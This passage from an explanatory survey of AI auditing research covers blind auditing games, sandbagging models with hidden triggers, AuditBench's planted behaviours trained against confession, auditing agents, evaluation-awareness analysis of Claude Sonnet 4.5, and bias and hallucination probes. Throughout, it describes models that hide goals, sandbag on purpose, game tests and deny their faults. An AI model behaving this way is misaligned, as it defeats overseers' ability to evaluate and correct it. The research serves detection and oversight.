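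Marks and colleagues first took Team 1's quick win as evidence that the SAE had exposed knowledge the model was hiding. They later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search used a small separate model, so it could not have revealed what the audited model knew. The SAE feature may likewise have responded only to text about AI systems behaving oddly.

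In other tests the SAE did better than semantic search. When the input was an actual recipe with unwanted chocolate rather than a description of the habit, the search usually failed, but the relevant SAE features were active. The researchers also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Only 83 of the SAE's million features were active there more than 90% of the time, few enough for an auditor to read through, and two of them concerned reward-model bias. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they had trained the SAE on text that included the invented documents.

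They also measured what queries alone could extract. With a prefilled private note, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or training on human feedback. When the model continued ordinary text about "the assistant", outside the chat format, it revealed crucial information in 11.4% of samples. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, the rate was 1.2%. When random noise was added to the activations, the rate always stayed below 1%.

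These leaks may depend on how well a model has learned to keep its secret. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same invented documents, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. After they trained the model not to confess, its continued text and the user messages it invented revealed almost nothing.

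In an SAE trained on ordinary conversations, without the documents, one of the 20 features most active at the assistant's marker was active wherever the model exploited a mistake, such as when it gave a country's population in brackets or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama model, however, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game with this model and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

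### Sandbagging games and false alarms

Every team in Anthropic's game examined a faulty model, so no team could wrongly accuse a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which that mistake was possible. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones deliberately underperformed on tests. The red team could also give any model distracting habits that did not affect its scores.

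Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar, built on Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before its instructions. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only if its tool description was indented by the usual four spaces; with two spaces, it performed at full ability. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on a first phase using queries and probes, then 80 on a second phase in which it could also train the models. The last two columns show the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging.

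| Model | What the red team built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model made to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got about two or three right in each phase. The team's report after the first phase named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit for release. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a sound model.

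Reading transcripts misled the blue team badly. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it to copy one. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original as a trusted reference but still found Yew suspicious because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better.

The team also tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, along with irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than some sound models. The team correctly suspected Oak after it gained eight points on the hacking challenges, but similar gains also led the team to suspect sound models.

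Linear probes for deception, trained much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained theirs, were arguably the best method of the first phase. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tasks. After the game, the researchers supplied Cedar's password and the scores fell, which supports the reading that the probes had detected something about the sandbagging. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it had some reason for this:

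- Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped.
- Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a set of harmless conversations.
- The probes failed on Oak. The team discovered this by telling Oak to underperform and seeing that its scores did not rise.

The team found its most useful method in the second phase. It trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model's accuracy improved on the rest of the test. The team had no time to do this with Yew, so the 95% for that model did not change. It also had no time to try the method on the hacking challenges, where the training would have raised Oak's accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Cedar improved sharply, and by more on the tasks where it had held back more. But Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions,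 and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing possible sandbagging but consider it less reliable for proving that a model was sandbagging.

After learning which models were sandbagging, they tried more internal methods. SAE features related to errors and refusal were active in both sandbagging models. However, on the same tests, the top feature in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B was related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. Adding noise to the weights improved the best score by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it was not, but the results overlapped too much to tell the two cases apart.

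The blue team had done better in an easier trial game, in which the red team trained the sandbaggers on the outputs of models told to underperform and gave the sound models no distracting habits. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no sound model. The two games together involved ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a general detection rate.

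### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

Researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps by running an AI agent through the same auditing game many times, starting afresh each time, which human auditors can't do because they know the answer after the first game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three such agents. One investigates a model using chat, searches of training data and interpretability tools. In the game that Marks and colleagues devised, it found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

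According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the 42% figure may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. Another agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

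### AuditBench

A result from a single model with a planted fault may depend on that model's peculiarities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation. Others are rarer, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

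The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document training, they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Before being trained not to confess, models whose faults were planted using documents confessed in about 51% of responses to test prompts, and those whose faults were planted using conversations did so in about 9%. The researchers collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the incriminating content, and used the results to train the models against confessing in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the rewritten answers and further examples of the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization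 (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively. Combining the two ways of planting faults with the two ways of training against confession gave four models for each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

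| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, invented user messages or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Invented user messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools use no activations. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results. The best tool has the target continue plain text outside the chat format. On models planted with documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs when they were fine-tuned against confession and 82.6% when they were trained with KTO. These figures imply an average of only about 31% on models planted with conversations. The tool has a model produce documents,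 and half of the models were trained on documents describing their fault, so its lead may be due more to how the researchers planted the behaviours than to a general advantage in auditing.

Five tools used internal states: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles, steering toward honesty and steering toward confession. The easiest models to audit were those whose faults were planted with documents and which were then fine-tuned not to confess. On these, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and the five tools averaged 46.9%. On models fine-tuned the same way but whose faults were planted with conversations, the tools changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points when the faults came from documents and 3.8 points when they came from conversations. The four groups are equal in size, so the gains and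 losses almost cancel out overall.

This average is low largely because of honesty steering. The other four internal tools average about 38 or 39% over all 56 models, roughly three percentage points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and steering toward confession were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group.

Internal tools made some faults much easier to find. One model criticises attempts to regulate AI, but only when the conversation is about specific legislation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With SAEs it found the behaviour in eight runs, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one and five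 others in its group of 14, so the tools may do less well on new models.

The added tools helped little, if at all, on the hardest models, which had faults planted with conversations and were trained with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so all these percentages measure recall, and the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would falsely accuse a sound model. A run can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. *Distill to Detect* (2026) examines models with planted preferences, such as for owls or Fanta. It uses the same agent, runs 30 sessions per model, and credits a session only if the final report names the exact preference.

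### Why good evidence may not help the agent

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them without an agent. They ran a tool on a model and had another model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper model makes up for this by generating varied prompts that the agent does not generate itself.

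A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false confessions. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Petri helped the agent identify a model that defers to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But on a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

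An auditing agent can have relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model with a planted fault responds to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model was cheating on tests. Text can be just as hard to interpret. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

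These failures concern one small model with a fixed budget, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. The information an agent starts with may matter too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can depend on which resources, such as a codebase, Petri's auditors receive before they test coding agents for sycophancy, compliance with harmful instructions and cheating on impossible tasks.

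### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Blind audits need planted faults because someone has to know the right answer. But a fault that arises by accident may look different inside the model, and planting could make a fault unusually easy to find. The documents in the game by Marks and colleagues stated the hidden goal outright, and all three winning teams found those documents. A natural goal might develop from millions of ordinary examples, none of which mentions it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that training on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in the activations. An auditor might detect these traces without learning to find a more diffuse fault.

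In other respects planted faults may be harder to find, because red teams train their models directly to conceal them. Training taught Cedar when and how to underperform, so it did not have to work this out itself. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might have to plan this in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. Taylor and colleagues add that Cedar and Oak may not represent themselves as underperforming, in which case a probe for deception could work better on a model that does. But such a model might also adapt to the audit and resist training that would expose its abilities.

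AuditBench gives some idea of how much the method of planting matters. Every group of models had the same 14 behaviours, but average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a natural fault would resemble, so neither figure estimates how often an audit of an ordinary model would succeed.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result supports only the conclusion that Anthropic's audit would probably notice a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

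Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversational agent brought out several unexpected tendencies in Claude 4, including one that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It found them through conversation, without reading activations. Auditors cannot count what it missed because they have no list of known faults to compare with its findings.

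## Studies of bias and error inside models

Bias usually arises without anyone planting it, but auditors can test for it by giving a model two copies of an input that differ only in a name or some other marker of a person's group, and measuring how often the decisions differ. They then look for the activations that encode the marker, remove that information and run both copies again. If the decisions no longer differ, the information was probably part of the cause.

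One test for bias in a model starts by changing the name on a résumé, a method from research on employers. In 2003 Bertrand and Mullainathan published a field experiment on whether applicants named Emily and Greg were more employable than applicants named Lakisha and Jamal. Unlike an employer who has already read a résumé, a model can judge it afresh under another name, because each run can start without any memory of the last. An auditor can therefore observe both decisions on the same résumé.

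### Representing a group and using it in a decision

A model may represent a person's gender or race without that information affecting its output, just as it may represent a user's politics without pandering to them. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for gender information that does affect the output.

A direction can also affect decisions without making them discriminatory. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for expertise changed hiring rates in every model, but that the rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the group marker changes the decision, as well as evidence about what happens inside the model.

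### Tracing gender through a network

Vig and colleagues borrowed a method called causal mediation analysis, which they explain with a medical example. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect on recovery from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, the intermediate step corresponding to the aspirin can be a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text).

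The researchers gave versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the next word was "he" with a probability of 3.1% and "she" with 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

It would be 0 if the change made no difference. Much of it is ordinary grammar, since "he" is the expected pronoun for a man, and the stereotype lies in the 0.14. To find out which parts of the network carry the effect, the researchers measured two more quantities for each part:

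- For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but gave the part the activation it would have had for "man".
- For the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" but held the part at its activation for "nurse".

A few parts of the network produced most of the effect. On sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, ten of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as all 144, and the effect came mostly from the middle layers. For individual neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. On the sentences about professions, the average total effect was 0.12 in an untrained copy of the network and 112 after training, so the effect came from training.

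Such a map may not apply to another model. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to models that had been trained further, in some cases to reduce gender bias, and found that the layers containing the most influential heads varied between models.

Mediation analysis identifies parts of a network, but a neuron may respond to many unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead traced effects through the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers studied a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, trained on data in which gender was a misleading clue. Many of the features it relied on detected gendered pronouns or names. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN", which are legitimate evidence of a profession. The researchers removed gender-related features, such as one for female-related words in biographies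 of women.

This method depends on a person judging which features are relevant to the task. A newer method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) predicts professions about as accurately with fewer features. Its measure of how much gender information leaks into the result stays near 50%, the target for balanced data.

### When realistic details bring bias back

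In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the full procedure to hiring. They asked models to screen applicants for information technology jobs and decide whether to interview them. The résumés were real, but the researchers varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones from Google and Mistral.

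Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "Yes" or "No".

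Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached 12 points, and for one combination of model, context and instruction the gap was 15 points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, which had seemed a likely cause.

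Other studies have found bias in the opposite direction. *BiasLab* (2026) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which also varies only the name on each résumé, reports that racial bias reverses between generations of models and depends on the prompt. An auditor therefore cannot assume which group a new model will favour, or that a model that shows no bias with one prompt will show none with another.

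Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent demographic group changed, and found no mention there either.

### One pair of applicants, step by step

In one of these pairs, the same résumé appeared under the names Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). It described about 20 years of work in information technology, an engineering degree and a military background. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviewing Williams, saying her skills were transferable despite her government experience. It rejected Baker, citing an outdated résumé format, mostly government experience and a lack of work at modern technology companies. Both answers listed the same strengths and similar concerns, and each seems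 reasonable when read alone.

One pair is not enough to establish bias, because a model that picks its words at random may answer differently on a second run. Karvonen and Marks therefore compared interview rates over many pairs. The next step, described below for race, requires access to activations, so they could take it only with the open models.

First, they computed a direction at each layer from contrasting prompts, as for steering, using Black-associated and White-associated names in a separate set of invented decision scenarios. They divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. They then measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b. For any activation v, the edit is

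v′ = v − (u·v − b)u

Suppose the White average lies at 4 along u and the Black average at −2, so b is 1. If an activation from Baker's résumé lies at 3 and the matching one from Williams's lies at −1, the edit moves both to 1 by subtracting 2u from the first and adding 2u to the second. It leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, so the engineering degree should still count. The researchers made the corresponding edit for gender, applied both edits at every token in every layer, and asked the model for its decisions again.

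### What the edit achieved and what it cost

The edit always reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. It also worked on résumés without names, to which Karvonen and Marks added an affiliation with either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates affiliated with the historically Black institutions, and an edit based only on names reduced this preference too. Colleges differ in more than race, but this result is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

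To check for side effects, the researchers ran the models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and compared how many candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
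| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. This seems unlikely for Gemma 3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If two groups are the same size, raising the lower group's acceptance rate to match the other's increases the overall rate by half the gap, so closing a racial gap of 12 points would add only six. The edit probably also made the model less strict. A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

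Ideally, an internal audit would reveal a bias before anyone finds the prompt that triggers it, and the researchers also tried to do this. Models in which more of the influential SAE features concerned race or gender seemed to show larger gaps later, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They could not reliably predict which of the four instructions would fail.

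### Race in clinical models

Internal edits have been less successful in medicine. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that gender information was concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers. They could replace activations there to change patients' gender in generated case descriptions and alter predictions such as depression risk. Information about race was more spread out, and they could change it only partly.

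In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet the feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

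To test whether the feature affects decisions, the researchers asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent and strengthened the feature as the models answered. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, although the prompt had made the models state the patient's race at the start of the answer. The researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how often this produced a "Yes", so these figures probably exaggerate the feature's influence in normal use.

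Removing the feature helped in a simple task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition:

| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With an instruction against stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It helped much less when the models had to reason about a patient's history. Ahsan and Wallace gave them cases that were identical except for the patient's race, Black or white, and measured the difference in the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". The largest difference was 0.51, for the risk of uterine fibroids, which would raise a 50% chance of "Yes" to 62%. The smallest was 0.15, for cocaine abuse, which would raise it to 54%. On questions about pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the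 larger one favoured white patients.

The researchers then removed all the features they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial difference stayed the same in three of the five tests and fell by at most 0.05 in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected and made "Yes" more likely for white patients.

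These results are nearly the reverse of those for hiring, where instructions failed and the internal edit worked. Karvonen and Marks shifted activations in every layer along a direction computed from group averages, while Ahsan and Wallace removed a few SAE features from one layer, or from five in a further test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases race may be entangled with clinical concepts, so no small set of features contains it. Without a test of both methods on the same task, it is unclear whether the edit or the task explains the difference. Karvonen and Marks also cite an edit by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but did not work well when the wording of the prompt changed.

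*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that neurons linked to cues of race and ethnicity are consistently active on specialised text and influence what the models do with it. Two other studies examined models' outputs. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found stable sex biases that differ between models. When the models could decline to state a patient's sex, they assigned one less often, but differences in diagnosis remained. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) asked five models to invent patients and found that every model's racial mix differed from real US figures.

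Some outside tests find no gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment that gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, varying the patient's race and sex in every combination. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations. However, all such audits of pain treatment had stated the patient's race and sex explicitly. A model may be more biased when it has to infer them from the rest of the record than when it reads "Black woman".

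### Catching invented facts as the model writes them

Researchers also use activations to look for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce when they lack information. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, focused on names, dates, citations and similar details, because a detector can flag each one as soon as it appears. They had models write long answers to factual questions, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each detail as supported or not. They trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at each token.

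They compared these probes with measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers.

| Method | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small trained changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

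The best probe misses more than a quarter of the invented details and wrongly flags one in ten of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues tried using a probe to stop the model before it answered a short factual question incorrectly. To reduce errors substantially, they had to give up about half of the correct answers.

The labels limit both the training and the measurement. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The method also does not target false relations between real things, such as crediting a real discovery to the wrong scientist.

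The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.87, so they learned more than how to recognise invented names. They worked almost as well on text by other models, with AUROCs usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. As in the test that read Gemini's reports through another model, these activations come from the model reading the text, so the signal may reflect that model's knowledge of the facts or what doubtful text looks like.

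*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate model as the reader to find statements that a source document does not support. It warns that the same labelling rules produced its training and test data, so a good score might only mean that the probe learned those rules. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable inputs to the prompt, which improves on plain linear probes, at least on data like the training data.

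### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, investigated why a model invents facts about some names and not others. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched for SAE features that were active only on known names or only on unknown ones. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and both distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

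Steering showed that these features affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. They could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect on refusals but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to later attention heads, which usually collect facts from the position of the name. The unknown-name feature makes these heads attend to that position less.

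They also looked for signs of doubt just before the model answered. The best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It is most active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The models did not report such doubts well, and still leaned toward "Yes" when asked whether they were sure they knew an unknown name.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

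These features suggest how an honest mistake might look different from a lie inside a model. If a model says that Wilson Brown was born in Chicago, the unknown-name feature should be active, and the activations should not contain his true birthplace. If the model has learned where LeBron James was born but deliberately names another city, the known-name feature should be active, and the activations may also contain the right city. A false statement about a familiar name would then be better grounds for suspecting a lie than one about an unfamiliar name. This is an inference from separate experiments. Ferrando and colleagues studied only questions that the models tried to answer or declined, and did not instruct the models to lie.

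A model can also make a mistake without any sign of uncertainty. If it has learned a popular misconception, it may recognise every name in the question and give the wrong answer as confidently as a correct one. An error detector may miss this because the model represents the wrong answer as true.

The distinction is less clear when a model registers that a name is unfamiliar but gives a birthplace anyway. It has no true answer to contradict, so the birthplace is a guess presented as a fact. If the model then says it looked the answer up, that claim is a knowing falsehood. One of the planted-fault models in the lie-detection experiments combines the two by inventing citations and denying that it does so.

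A probe trained only to separate false statements from true ones may flag both mistakes and lies. The probes that separated deliberate errors in mathematics from correct answers might also flag accidental errors. To test whether a probe can distinguish the two, researchers would need both kinds of error on the same questions, so that the only difference is whether the model had the correct answer available.

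### Proxies, missing groups and rival definitions of fairness

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés designed for Singapore. The résumés had no names but varied in languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities. The models could still infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for an explanation sometimes seemed to increase the bias.

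Similarly, an internal edit may remove a direction for race but leave one for a hobby or neighbourhood that has the same effect on the decision. If auditors also remove these proxies, they may remove legitimate evidence. Ahsan and Wallace note that if race and clinical concepts are entangled, someone has to decide whether a clinical feature is a proxy for race, which is what the tool was meant to determine.

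Auditors also find only the biases they test for. Karvonen and Marks compared Black with White candidates and men with women, but did not examine other ethnic groups, age, disability, pregnancy or non-binary identities. The clinical SAE study covered two racial groups and used records from a single hospital. Methods that work for one group may not work for another. When Vig and colleagues measured the probability of "they" instead of "he" or "she", the effect was spread much more evenly across the layers, so no small set of neurons accounted for it.

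Even a complete audit needs a definition of fairness, and common definitions conflict. Counterfactual fairness requires a model to make the same decision about a person regardless of which group they appear to belong to. Equal average rates do not guarantee this. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the candidates' names. It selects only the Black candidate for an interview in 60 pairs and only the White candidate in another 60. Both groups have the same interview rate, even though the name changed the decision in 120 pairs.

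Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions for each group, even when the groups differ in ways relevant to the decision. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 from the first and 30 from the second are qualified. A model that ignores group and classifies every applicant correctly will select 40 and 30 for interview, which violates parity. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject qualified people from the first group or select unqualified people from the second. In medicine, parity could mean ignoring a real difference in how common a disease is in each group. Ahsan and Wallace therefore reject parity as a goal for clinical models and try to remove the influence of race only where it is irrelevant to the task.

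## Developers' internal audits of their own models

Large AI companies usually publish a system card, a long report on the tests they ran before release, with each new model. Since 2025 some cards have also covered the model's activations. Unlike blind audits, these analyses have no planted fault to score the findings against. Much of the work concerns evaluation awareness, because if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the card's other results are too favourable.

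### How training changed Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes what the company believes was the first internal audit of a leading model before release. The researchers ran an early saved copy of Sonnet 4.5 and the finished version on the same texts, then looked for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features whose activity differed most. On tests of misbehaviour, the features that had become more active included one for fake or suspicious content, one for fiction and one for machine-generated text. On one set of tests, the researchers measured the features only while the model processed the prompt, so the model's later remarks about a test could not have caused the increase.

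Some changes suggested that the model's behaviour had really improved. For example, a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters became less active on the tests.

The researchers also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. At each step both models give every possible next token a score, and the researchers picked tokens using

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

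An α of 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, −1 gives Sonnet 4, and 1 doubles the difference between them. The amplified model said more often, and earlier in its answers, that a situation was a test. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 treated company emails as real, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. The suspicion was already present in Sonnet 4.5's scores, but too weak to appear in its answer. This method needs only the scores, so an auditor with grey-box access to both models could use it.

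### Suppressing the representation of a test

A feature can grow without affecting what the model does, so Anthropic used steering to test whether evaluation awareness made Sonnet 4.5 behave better. It chose 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features, and four came from contrasting prompts. The researchers counted the model's misaligned actions on a set of tests, then ran the tests again while steering against one direction at every token.

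The main tests were honeypots, invented situations that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong.

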